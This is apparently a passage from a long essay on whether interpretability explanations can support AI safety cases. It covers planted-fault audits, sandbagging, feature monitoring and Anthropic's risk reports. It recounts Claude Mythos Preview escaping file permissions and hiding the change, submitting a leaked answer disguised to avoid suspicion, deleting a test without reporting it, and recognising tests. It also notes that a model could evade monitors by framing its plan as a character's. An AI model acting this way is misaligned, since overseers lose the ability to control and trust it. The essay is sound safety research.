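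The tools also generally did best when they could compare a quirky model with the original, which M's auditors can't do. The models were very small and their quirks were harmless, so the exact percentages may not apply to M. But the experiment shows that a detection rate can depend as much on how researchers made the test models as on the quality of the audit.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for odd behaviour that models already had, rather than planting faults, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30.

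They then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether particular edits would change such behaviours. It could read the original conversation and, in some trials, also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE. None of the three improved its predictions. Changing the settings, prompts and predicting model did not help either.

Karvonen and colleagues think the same kinds of tool had done better in audits of planted faults because a planted fault often shows up as a concept that is out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something already in the prompt, such as a parameter's name. The tools tended to pick up both the cause and the behaviour but rarely the link between them. The link was explicit in the natural language autoencoder's output for only 0.6% of the edits that changed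 a behaviour.

The researchers also examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, including the model that replied in Russian to English prompts. Claude Opus could guess each cause from only a description of the behaviour. The tool may still have saved the original investigators time, but these cases are weak evidence that it can reveal causes nobody would otherwise think of.

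This study gives only indirect evidence about hidden goals. Simple prompt edits could reveal the causes of the behaviours it examined, and a hidden goal might look more like a planted secret than like a misleading parameter name. The study also did not let the tools change activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result they were meant to predict. Still, the explanations failed on questions whose answers researchers could check, which is a reason to trust them less when nobody can check the answer.

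Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. AISI's red team trained Cedar directly to imitate a weaker model, so Cedar never had to reason about when to underperform. A model that developed sandbagging by itself might have to reason about it in writing, where auditors could read that reasoning. Auditors who do poorly against a determined red team may therefore have a better chance of finding an accidental fault.

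It would help to test audit methods on more models that nobody has tampered with. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests a method on such models, though the method doesn't use explanations. The researchers fine-tune a limited share of a model's parameters and treat how quickly the model learns a behaviour as a possible sign that the behaviour was already there. The method's reliability depends critically on the share of parameters they train.

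The audited models are also often weaker than the ones developers release. By February 2026, Anthropic had run its main exercises on versions of Claude Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, while its most capable model was Opus 4.6. Haiku 3.5 was the only one it had trained extensively to make its fault hard to discover. Anthropic acknowledges that it had not fully repeated the exercises on its most capable models, which are the most likely to evade detection.

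A rough calculation shows how much transfer matters. Suppose M's auditors had caught all 56 of 56 planted faults, which would put their detection rate at 95% or more. If natural faults were harder to find by the same proportion as the distilled quirks, that lower bound would fall to about 38% ($0.95 \times 16.3/41.1$), and the likelihood ratio of a clean result would fall from 19 to 1.6. Fifty-six perfect audits would then provide no more assurance than three did without this adjustment. The true proportion for M could be higher or lower, and planting more faults of the same kind would not reveal it.

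M's developer could reduce this uncertainty by planting faults in copies of M, using several training methods including distillation, and mixing in copies with harmless changes. Auditors would then examine the copies without knowing which were which, using the same tools and thresholds as in the real audit. This would address the difference in capability and measure false alarms. It would not show how closely any of the planted faults resembled a goal that M had acquired by accident.

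## Proposed safety arguments that rely on explanations

Some researchers have worked out where explanations could fit in a safety case, but no model's release depended on their work. The most detailed example concerns a small medical model that does a task doctors already understand well. Proposals for frontier models rely more heavily on explanations, and there is much less to check those explanations against.

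### A model for taking patients off ventilators

Intensive-care doctors have to judge when a patient can breathe without a ventilator. If they remove the breathing tube too early, they may urgently have to put it back. If they wait too long, the patient faces a continued risk of complications such as pneumonia. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, wrote a partial safety case for a neural network that uses 25 pieces of patient data to predict whether a patient will be ready within the next hour. The main claim is that the network meets one safety requirement, which is that its predictions of readiness are timely. Three kinds of explanation support claims lower in the argument:

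| Claim | Explanation | What the claim still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training reflects the safety requirement | The training patients who most influenced a prediction | Evidence about other training choices |
| The network relies on clinically valid factors | A ranking of inputs by importance | Clinicians' judgement of the ranking |
| Predictions are robust | Changes to a patient's data that reverse the prediction | The same test on many more patients |

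For the claim about training, the researchers trained one network with patients who had needed the tube back within 48 hours and another without them. They picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed and the second network was right. Then they estimated how each training patient $z$ had affected the error on that test patient:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

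Here $L$ is the network's error on one patient, $\nabla$ takes the derivatives of that error with respect to the network's weights, and $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the training error. A positive value means that giving $z$ slightly more weight in training would make the test prediction worse. Three of the 15 most harmful training patients had needed the tube put back in, and the researchers left all such patients out when training the final network. That count is evidence for leaving them out only if they made up much less than a fifth of the training data, but medical research on premature tube removal also gave the decision some support.

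The argument centres on the importance ranking. Sedation level came first, followed by the oxygen fraction, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. The ranking matched clinicians' expectations and a published checklist, but this is evidence about the network only if the ranking accurately reflects how the network uses its inputs. Jia and colleagues separately claim that their attribution method was a reasonable choice, and give general reasons such as its ability to handle outputs that have levelled off. They could strengthen this claim by showing that the method produces a different ranking for a network with scrambled weights. Their baseline was an imaginary patient with the lowest recorded value for every input, and a different baseline might have changed the ranking.

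To test robustness, they searched for altered versions of one patient's data that would change the prediction from "keep ventilating" to "ready". The three versions they found each changed at least five entries, which they took as a sign of robustness. However, this doesn't rule out a version that changes fewer entries. They mark this part of the argument as unfinished because it covers only one patient.

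Jia and colleagues call explanations valuable but not sufficient. Researchers have no agreed way to evaluate explanation methods, so a method can do well on one test and badly on another. An explanation also only describes what the model does, so a clinician has to judge whether the model should be doing it. The safety case would also need evidence about data quality and software correctness, and a hospital would often want clinical trials before using the network.

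A safety case may also have to argue that a model is interpretable enough for its purpose. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, proposed a reusable argument of this kind for safety-critical systems. In *Interpretability requirements*, Ward contrasts a project that must explain accidents afterwards, for legal reasons, with one that cannot permit an accident and so needs to predict the model's behaviour. An explanation of one past decision may satisfy a court, but the developer of a frontier model needs explanations that also hold for decisions the model hasn't made yet.

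### Whether a useful explanation has to be faithful

Some critics think post-hoc explanations don't belong in medicine at all. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) sets out these critics' case before answering it. Cynthia Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong, because a completely faithful one would be equivalent to the model and make the original model unnecessary. Boris Babic and colleagues call them "fool's gold" and say they rationalise outputs and give users a false sense of understanding. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues add that knowing how a model reached an answer is no reason to accept it. Experiments have found that empty explanations can raise trust as much as real ones, and that explanations sometimes make people defer to a machine more or perform worse with it.

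Rudin's argument shows only that an explanation shorter than the model must leave something out. What remains can still be true. For example, the one-line explanation "This network ignores the patient's ethnicity" could be exactly right.

Hatherley and colleagues mostly argue instead that explanations can help without being faithful. In one study, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also saw heat maps. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are false. Human experts' explanations have the same problems with bias and overconfidence, yet hospitals rely on them. Developers can reduce the risks, for example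 by making doctors record their own judgement before they see the system's.

This is a good defence of showing heat maps to radiologists, because researchers can count how many lesions the radiologists find with and without them. The heat map is then part of the system under test, and the safety case can rest on the test results. But M's developer wants to use an explanation as evidence of what M is doing internally, so the explanation has to be faithful, and nobody can count how many hidden goals the auditors correctly identified in released models. The comparison with human experts doesn't help much, since an expert's account of their own reasoning would not normally count in a safety case as proof that they have no ulterior motive.

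### Watching for features of high concern

Anthropic's proposal for frontier models relies much more on explanations. Roger Grosse's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) considers models that could cause a catastrophe through misuse or autonomous action. (ASL-4 is one of the AI safety levels in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which ranks systems by risk.) One sketch uses interpretability to argue that such a model is not secretly working towards sabotage. Of the other two, one argues that outside controls would contain a deceptive model, and one argues that training gave the model no incentive to deceive.

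In the interpretability sketch, the developer uses sparse autoencoders or a similar method to find "features of high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan. It monitors these features after release, and if they activate more than a handful of times, it withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one. The developer also steers features to see whether the model would behave differently if it believed it was deployed rather than being tested. To validate the tools, one team trains misaligned models and another tries to detect them. The developer must not use the monitored features as training targets.

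Unlike M's audit, monitoring covers the deployment itself, so the developer no longer has to argue that a sample of transcripts resembles it. Instead, the developer has to show that a feature would activate early enough for someone to prevent the harm.

The withdrawal rule also requires very few false alarms. If a model has 100 million conversations and a "handful" means five, the false-alarm rate must stay below one in 20 million. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 60 million harmless conversations with no alarms. That may be feasible, because harmless conversations are plentiful. But a stricter alarm threshold also makes the monitor more likely to miss a real plan, and the developer has no natural examples for measuring how often that happens.

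It isn't clear how a developer would find these features. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* points out that a feature of high concern must almost never activate in normal use, or the developer would have to withdraw the model. Dictionary methods generally learn only features active in their training data. The developer could look for high-concern features in an earlier version of the model, in transcripts of harmful behaviour written by someone else, or in a model prompted or altered to behave badly. Each option assumes that the feature will work the same way when the released model forms a harmful plan of its own. Goldowsky-Dill thinks developers could gather enough evidence to believe this is likely, but not enough to be highly confident.

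Features that are harmful only in some contexts are easier to study. For example, a model may deceive people harmlessly while playing a dishonest car salesman. The resulting "deception" feature might also activate when the model vouches for code it has sabotaged, but someone would have to test this.

A reply defending the sketch acknowledged that finding features of high concern is an open problem. It suggested combining features, so that an alarm sounds when "harmful intent" is active and features that attribute the thought to a fictional character are not. This could reduce false alarms from novels and role-play, but a model could then avoid detection by representing its own plan as a character's.

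Grosse's sketches are hypothetical examples rather than Anthropic policy, and they come with the warning that none "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

### A layer of defence or a guarantee

An international research agenda, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), lists interpretability among the methods that could help developers build safety cases. It says interpretability methods offer a unique way to assess a model's internal cognition, and might let researchers find and change representations of deception or malice. It also sets a sensible condition for progress: the methods should scale, and should find and fix flaws better than black-box baselines (methods that use only inputs and outputs). Sparse autoencoders did not meet this condition in most of the audits and probe comparisons described earlier.

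Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful. He compares the goal to a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and wrote in 2025 that recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track. Such a scan is intuitively appealing because it should be much harder for a deceptive model to fake its internal computations than to tell its developers what they want to hear.

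Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, used to accept that argument. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) now says that interpretability can't meet the standard the argument applies to behavioural tests either. Current tools make errors even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. It is also extremely hard to show that a model contains no mechanism for deception, because researchers may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough. Nanda suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough definition of "highly reliable". Auditors would have to catch about 3,000 independent planted faults in a row to demonstrate a detection rate that high with 95% confidence ($0.999^{3{,}000} \approx 0.05$).

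Nanda is pessimistic that interpretability can provide high reliability, especially for systems far more capable than people, but he expects it to be useful as one layer among several, particularly if its errors differ from those of other methods. He is also unsure how far his forecast will hold, because large numbers of AI researchers might find a better method or inspect every feature.

One commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Others replied that explanations so far account for at most 20 to 50% of the small components they cover, and that even a good reconstruction could carry unexplained information in the exact strengths of its features. Another commenter argued that released models get far more training in how to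 sound friendly than the models in most experiments. If so, those experiments may understate how useful internal evidence is in practice compared with models' outputs, which is a fair reason to keep explanations in a safety case.

Barez and colleagues write that the usefulness of interpretability for AI safety is still debated, and that the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is largely untested. Like Nanda, they recommend treating interpretability as one component of layered defences. They also list evaluation methods among the field's most pressing open problems, four years after Jia and colleagues complained that there was no agreed way to evaluate explanations.

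### What safety engineers think is missing

Feakins and colleagues object to how AI developers build the whole safety argument. Developers justify using safety cases by citing how well they have worked in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That record gives no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI if developers leave out the techniques those industries use.

Critics who draw a comparison with aircraft engines complain that AI safety cases focus on release and neglect the rest of a system's life. Engineers normally begin by listing the events that could cause harm, estimating how likely and severe each one is, and deciding how to reduce the risk. They record this in a hazard log and keep updating it until the system is retired. AI developers analyse hazards too, but perhaps inconsistently. For example, a model with a badly specified goal might count as hazardous only once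 someone can foresee billions of dollars of damage.

Their own example starts from the claim that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two hazardous events, deceptive alignment (a model pretending to share its developers' goals) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, it includes controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. An explanation could then support a particular control, such as a monitor, without having to establish that the model is safe.

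An explanation is better used here, because the failure of one method doesn't defeat the whole argument. But organizing the argument more clearly doesn't show how often a deception monitor misses deception. UK AISI makes the related point that most of the crucial details in an AI safety case will depend on scientific debate about experiments, however structured the case is.

British safety regulation could also justify using an imperfect method, because it expects operators to reduce risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. On that principle, a developer might have to use explanations because they cost little and sometimes catch faults, but using them would not show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

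Some differences from older industries would remain even if AI developers copied their methods more closely. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that classical safety cases rely on a fixed specification and hazards that engineers can list in advance. Developers discover many of a general model's abilities only after training, and its behaviour depends on prompts, tools and updates that the organisation using it may not control.

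### What survives the move to a general model

The ventilator network does one task, and clinicians can say in advance which inputs should matter. M can do many tasks, including some that its developer hasn't thought of. Several steps of the medical argument depend on that difference:

| Step in the ventilator argument | Does it work for M? |
|---|---|
| State one requirement for one task | No, because the list of hazards is open-ended |
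| Compare the network with simpler, readable models | No, because no readable model can do M's work |
| Trace a bad prediction to the training data | Yes, as a way to find faults |
| Check important factors against expert knowledge | Only for tasks where experts agree on the right factors |
| Search for small changes that reverse a decision | Yes for one decision, but not for M's behaviour in general |
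| Confirm the result in a trial | Partly, because M may recognise the trial or have no reason to misbehave in it |
| Recompute the explanations after each update | Yes, though updates may be frequent |

Jia and colleagues could justify using a network that needed post-hoc explanations by showing that it performed better than logistic regression, a model people can read directly. On a ranking score where guessing gets 0.5, the network scored 0.923 and logistic regression 0.827. A hospital that thought the gain too small could choose logistic regression, but M's developer has no readable alternative and can only choose between M, another opaque model and no release.

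Checking the important factors is the hardest step to replace. Clinicians had a checklist for weaning patients, but there is no checklist of internal features for an honest model. M's developer could do part of this step by dividing M's work into familiar tasks. If M chooses suppliers, for instance, its choices should depend on price, quality and delivery time, and not on a supplier's connection to M's developer. An explanation could support the claim that M chooses this way, and the developer could test it by changing one factor at a time. But these arguments would cover only the tasks the developer had listed, and a hidden goal might affect M's behaviour only in an unlisted task.

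## How developers' risk reports use explanation evidence

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues, much as a safety case would, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging the organisations that rely on them. One of its claims, similar to the one about M, is that the model has no "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful goals that could motivate it across a wide range of ordinary work. In 2025 Anthropic supported this claim almost entirely with behavioural evidence. By 2026 it was also using explanations, which have so far been more useful for exposing bad behaviour than for ruling it out. These documents all come from one company, and other developers may weigh such evidence differently.

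### From no role to a supporting one

In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) made three main claims: that the model was unreliable at very complex tasks, that it could not reliably cover its tracks during them, and that it was unlikely to have "dangerous goals or values that are stable across interactions". Evidence for the third claim included well over a dozen kinds of behavioural test and hundreds of hours of human probing. Anthropic wrote that it had not used interpretability tools "in any significant way". It still rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage as very low, though not completely negligible.

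In the pilot report, Anthropic said it expected these tools to give firmer assurance that a model was not deliberately undermining its tests. It thought this would become harder to rule out as models improved. It also said that, without its experience of similar earlier models, it would have hoped to rely more on evidence from the model's internals to rule out sandbagging. Explanations were to become the main support for the argument when a good track record and a lack of ability were no longer enough.

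They had a small part by the time of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, whose argument the February 2026 Risk Report repeats almost word for word. Anthropic now made three claims about goals alone:

1. Models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous coherent goals.
2. Its assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of any.
3. Opus 4.6 is "very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from us".

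Anthropic considers none of these claims sufficient alone. It also explains that if Opus 4.6 has no coherent harmful goal, the model is probably not resisting attempts to study it, which makes the other evidence about it easier to trust. A mistake about goals would therefore weaken much of the rest of the argument.

Explanations help to support all three claims. The first relies on earlier models' good record, which would prove little if one of them had been careful enough never to misbehave where people might notice. Anthropic thinks this very unlikely, mainly because it would expect to have seen warning signs from less careful failures first. It says the limited interpretability work on recent models provides further reassurance. For the second claim, interpretability is one of four sources of evidence, alongside simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use and external testing.

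Anthropic assesses the strength of the explanation evidence in its third claim. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of Opus 4.6, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated agents. Anthropic judges it "likely, though not certain" that such an investigation would have caught coherent misaligned goals that were active in many contexts. It does not think the investigation was likely to catch context-dependent misalignment that was inactive in the contexts the researchers studied.

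Its grounds are that interpretability has explained many phenomena in models and has been useful in assessments of real models and in exercises with planted faults. These are good reasons to believe the tools can find things, but they don't show how often several weeks of such work would miss a goal in a model like Opus 4.6. Person-weeks measure only effort. "Likely" could mean a 60% chance of detection or a 95% chance. If sound models always passed, a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 2.5 in the first case and 20 in the second.

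The restriction to broadly active goals matters even more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer thinks there is a 2% chance that a model has a coherent misaligned goal and an 8% chance that it has only a context-dependent one. Suppose also that the investigation catches 80% of coherent goals and no context-dependent ones, and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the remaining doubt is

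$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.2 + 0.08}{0.90 + 0.02 \times 0.2 + 0.08} \approx 8.5\%$$

The doubt about a coherent goal falls from 2% to 0.4%, but the total falls only from 10% to 8.5%. Anthropic therefore assumes that Opus 4.6 may have rare, undiscovered forms of context-dependent misalignment, and relies on monitoring and security to limit the harm.

Anthropic also says that it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive judgement from them. It compares this with neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out deception in people, and says it must therefore look for several kinds of evidence that agree. Much of its confidence that Opus 4.6 could not hide a goal comes from the model's limited abilities. For example, when researchers told it to carry out a secret side task under monitoring, it succeeded undetected only 18% of the time. This kind of evidence weakens as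 models become more capable, and no one has measured how much support explanations could provide in its place.

### What the readings of Mythos Preview revealed

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to a small group of partners in April, contains much more explanation evidence. The analysts used an activation verbalizer, steering experiments, and an SAE trained on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They did most of this work on earlier versions of Mythos Preview, so their findings may not fully describe the version the partners received.

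In one project, analysts monitored a model during training using SAE features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (scoring well in a way the task's designers did not intend). They periodically sampled training transcripts and flagged those in which a feature's peak activity reached the top 1% of a comparison set. A Claude-based tool grouped the flagged transcripts, and the analysts discarded groups in which, for instance, the model was just reading about the concept. They reviewed the most worrying of the remaining transcripts by hand.

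In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while Mythos Preview searched the file system for its task's grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as it considered this workaround. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions that it internally represented as moral ones.

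This is a sensible use of features even if some labels are poor, because a reviewer can read each flagged transcript and see whether the model did something odd. The method is much less useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. If the training transcripts resemble the comparison set, each feature will flag about 1% of them whether or not the model is honest.

In the two most alarming cases, the model broke a rule and then covered it up. In one, Mythos Preview lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to insert code into a configuration file so that the code would run with privileges the model was not supposed to have, and it designed the code to disable itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model gave an innocent explanation, that this would keep later file comparisons clean. But "strategic manipulation" features were active during the cleanup, and the verbalizer described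 it as "cleanup to avoid detection".

The transcript already proved that the model had got around its permissions, but it could not settle whether the innocent reason was the real one. The explanation added some evidence on that question. That evidence is only moderate, because Anthropic reports no experiment that changed those features in this episode to see whether the cleanup would disappear. Anthropic also warns that its verbalizer may make up details, and it treats a concept as solidly supported when it appears consistently in the verbalizer's output, especially at several positions in the text. This check guards well against isolated inventions but less well against guesses based on the topic, since neighbouring positions share the same topic and could all prompt the same guess.

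In the other case, the model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. An accidentally broad search returned the answer anyway. The model submitted it without saying where it came from, and widened the confidence interval so that it would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features related to manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active as it did so. Here the model's written reasoning already exposed the deception, so the features mainly corroborated it.

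### When a silent feature counts

In the same episode, no concerning features were active when Mythos Preview wrote the overly broad search, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that it was a genuine mistake. Like the argument about M, this infers an innocent intention from the absence of active concerning features. The inference is probably right here, since the model was debugging an unrelated problem at the time.

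In another case, Anthropic interpreted a missing signal differently. Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention the deletion in its final report. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the positions in the transcript, with phrases such as "grading will check this". The SAE showed no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to believe the verbalizer, and suspected that its SAEs might be too small to have learned the relevant feature.

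Both judgements may be correct, but if they are, the missing grader feature is a real example of the coverage problem in M's audit. Before the audit, M's developer would need to set a rule for when the absence of a feature counts as evidence. It could base the rule on tests of how often the SAE shows no relevant feature in cases where the answer is known.

Active features can be misleading too, because a feature that seems to drive a behavior can reduce it when amplified. In one session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials for a task and tried to extract them from another program's memory while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. When Anthropic strongly amplified this feature, the model searched less for credentials because it stopped and refused the task as unsafe. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, because the model then used ordinary means and never considered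 the risky method.

In some other settings, moderate amplification made misbehaviour more common, while at higher strengths the model mostly refused. Anthropic interprets these features as representing both a forbidden action and the fact that it is bad, so that a weak signal makes the action more salient and a strong one triggers refusal. For M's influence subclaim, a single attribution score, or an intervention at a single strength, could therefore give the wrong sign for a feature's effect.

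### Signs that the model recognised a test

Behavioural tests of Mythos Preview are less informative if it knew they were tests. To measure this, Anthropic applied its verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns in simulated audit conversations, and checked whether the resulting description mentioned an evaluation. It first removed conversations that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. The results were:

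| Reading of the model's turn | Share of audit turns |
|---|---|
| No sign of evaluation awareness | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Evaluation awareness, mostly unstated | 7.6% |

In one example, a user on a fictional darknet marketplace asked Mythos Preview to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and wrote about the real dangers of nuclear proliferation, but the verbalizer's output described a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". If that description is accurate, the refusal is weaker evidence of how the model would treat a real buyer.

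Anthropic ran a useful control on 465 transcripts of real coding work by its staff. Only seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%, showed signs of evaluation awareness, so the verbalizer does not report it indiscriminately. But the control can't rule out guessing from the topic alone, which might also lead a verbalizer to label ordinary coding as real work and a request for uranium as a test. Real transcripts with equally dramatic content would make a better control, and Anthropic acknowledges that false readings could be more common in real high-stakes use.

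A second method gave only limited support. The analysts built a probe from pairs of prompts that described the same situation with and without saying it was a test. They found that the probe was somewhat noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results. Both methods had flagged the four examples they published, which makes those examples more credible but also less typical.

Anthropic then tested whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour. It derived three directions in the model's activations, one each for recognising a test, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. It suppressed each one and reran its automated audits, using directions with unrelated meanings as controls. Suppression made the model mention testing less often and misbehave moderately more. The largest increase was in cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model.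 Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

This result is worrying because the model seems to behave somewhat better when it recognizes a test, so ordinary audits probably make it look a little too good. But it is reassuring that no dramatic deception appeared when the analysts weakened this recognition. They weakened it about as much as they could without making the model's outputs degenerate, though some recognition may have remained. A drop in how often the model mentions testing does not show that it no longer recognizes tests.

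Later results show why the effect of evaluation awareness on behaviour matters more than its rate. In the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic used internal readouts to score audit transcripts for evaluation awareness, and 43% scored 6 or higher. This figure and the earlier 7.6% do not show a trend, because the earlier one counts single turns. Most full investigations in Mythos Preview's audits contained some unstated awareness, though Anthropic says that later conversations that discussed testing openly may explain part of this. Critics objected in November 2026 that the effect of evaluation awareness on Mythos 5.2's behaviour had not been measured. Without that measurement, a reader cannot tell whether the audit results are slightly flattering or largely uninformative.

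### How much of this reached the risk rating

On the same day as the system card, Anthropic published a separate assessment of the risk from Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates that risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The explanation evidence available by then had played two different roles:

| Explanation evidence | Role | What it could be checked against |
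|---|---|---|
| Concealment features during the permissions workaround | Alarm | Code that disabled itself |
| Suspicion-avoiding features after the leaked answer | Alarm | The model's written reasoning |
| Unstated recognition of tests | Alarm | A probe that agreed only weakly |
| No concerning features during the accidental search | Reassurance | The surrounding task |
| Little extra deception when test awareness was suppressed | Reassurance | No model known to hide misbehaviour during tests |
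| No coherent goal found in several weeks' work on Opus 4.6 | Reassurance | No measured detection rate |

The two strongest alarms came with visible misconduct. The reassurances that matter most for the claim about goals had no comparable check.

Anthropic reaches its final judgement about Mythos Preview's goals by elimination. Its assessment found no unknown tendency that would raise the risk, which could mean that the model had none, that it hid one, or that the assessment never triggered one. Anthropic argues against hiding by citing tests in which the model could not reliably carry out secret tasks or keep a password secret through a long conversation. It argues against an untriggered tendency by citing monitored work inside the company, which probably included the kinds of opportunity that a harmful model would use. It concludes with "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview would not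 attempt any of the forms of sabotage that Anthropic considered.

In that final weighing, the suppression experiment is the only explanation-based evidence that Anthropic explicitly cites. Anthropic gives two main reasons for thinking that evaluation awareness did not spoil the assessment, and the experiment is the second, after the data from real use. Anthropic concedes that it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably reveal a model that behaves well only in tests. It also did not use the method in its most realistic audits, where the model worked with real tools and sometimes with copies of the company's own code.

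The update has no counterpart to February's section on open-ended interpretability work, and its alignment assessment gives no new estimate of what such work would catch. The update does repeat that limited investigations of recent models offer further reassurance. The omission is a little surprising, because the capability gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than between previous releases, and Anthropic therefore gave less weight to its experience with earlier models. In the pilot report, Anthropic had hoped to rely more on evidence from a model's internals in a situation close to this one. It had far more of that evidence by April 2026, but most of it concerned particular bad actions and not the absence of a goal.

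The evidence also doesn't match the claim. Anthropic suggests roughly measuring how coherent a model's misalignment is by the share of possible inputs that trigger misaligned computations, as judged by someone with perfect interpretability. The claim is therefore partly about what happens inside the model, even when its behaviour looks fine. Nobody has perfect interpretability, so most of the support has to come from the model's behaviour and the limits on its abilities.

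In a new exercise with a planted fault, Anthropic's alignment audit missed a model that added bugs to code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same external memory file. In February, Anthropic had listed findings that would cast doubt on its argument, including a study in which a model of similar ability got past all the audit methods and could still carry out one of the forms of sabotage. The new exercise comes close to meeting the first condition, getting past the audit methods, although Anthropic's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour. Anthropic considers the result consistent with its existing view that the assessment can miss behaviour that is rare or absent in the situations it covers.

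Anthropic protected the explanations from one kind of distortion by never using feature activity as a direct training signal, though it sometimes fixed training problems that the features had revealed. It says that it aims to find the root cause of such problems first, and to develop the fix without using its audits and monitors, as researchers hold back a test set. These precautions address the worry about training against a detector well, but repeated fixes can still favour faults that the tools miss.

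### The August rating and the outside reviews

Anthropic's next full Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low", so the change is not a sign that an explanation had uncovered a dangerous goal. The argument now had eight claims. The first, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, again concerns what the models can do rather than their goals.

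The Next Web considered another disclosure more serious, that Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for about eleven months. Reading the model's activations could not have revealed this, because the fault was in the system around the model. Even an accurate explanation of the model would therefore not have corrected that part of the safety argument.

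Outside reviewers have found other errors of this kind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, received redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's pilot report, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's questions revealed a misunderstanding within the company about how it had trained Opus 4. Anthropic acknowledged that the training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning. That affected how far anyone could trust the reasoning as evidence, and only people who knew how the training had worked could have corrected the misunderstanding.

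METR (2026) reviewed the argument for Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found several subclaims weak without further analysis and experiments. It also said its confidence rested partly on the model's having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. M's developer could not use that evidence in a safety case written before release. Even after release, a few weeks without an incident would do little to rule out a goal that M pursues only rarely.

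The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found Anthropic's August report moderately reassuring overall. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones Anthropic disclosed, and had not expected it to disclose them all. His judgement assumes that the company did not leave out the worst mistakes without saying so.

Readers of the explanation evidence have to make a similar assumption. Anthropic says it published only a few of many flagged training transcripts, and its analysts also chose which features and verbalizer phrases to show. Outsiders can check whether the conclusions follow from the published examples, but without the model's weights they cannot train a second SAE on Mythos Preview or look for transcripts in which the same features were active and nothing was wrong. Anthropic could make its readings easier to judge by publishing the full list of features it monitored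 and the number of flagged transcripts that reviewers found harmless.

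## What accident inquiries found wrong with safety cases

The best-documented failure of a safety case concerns Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. The inquiry concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the accident. Most of the errors the inquiry found could also occur in M's audit, where some would be harder to catch than on an aircraft.

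### The loss of Nimrod XV230

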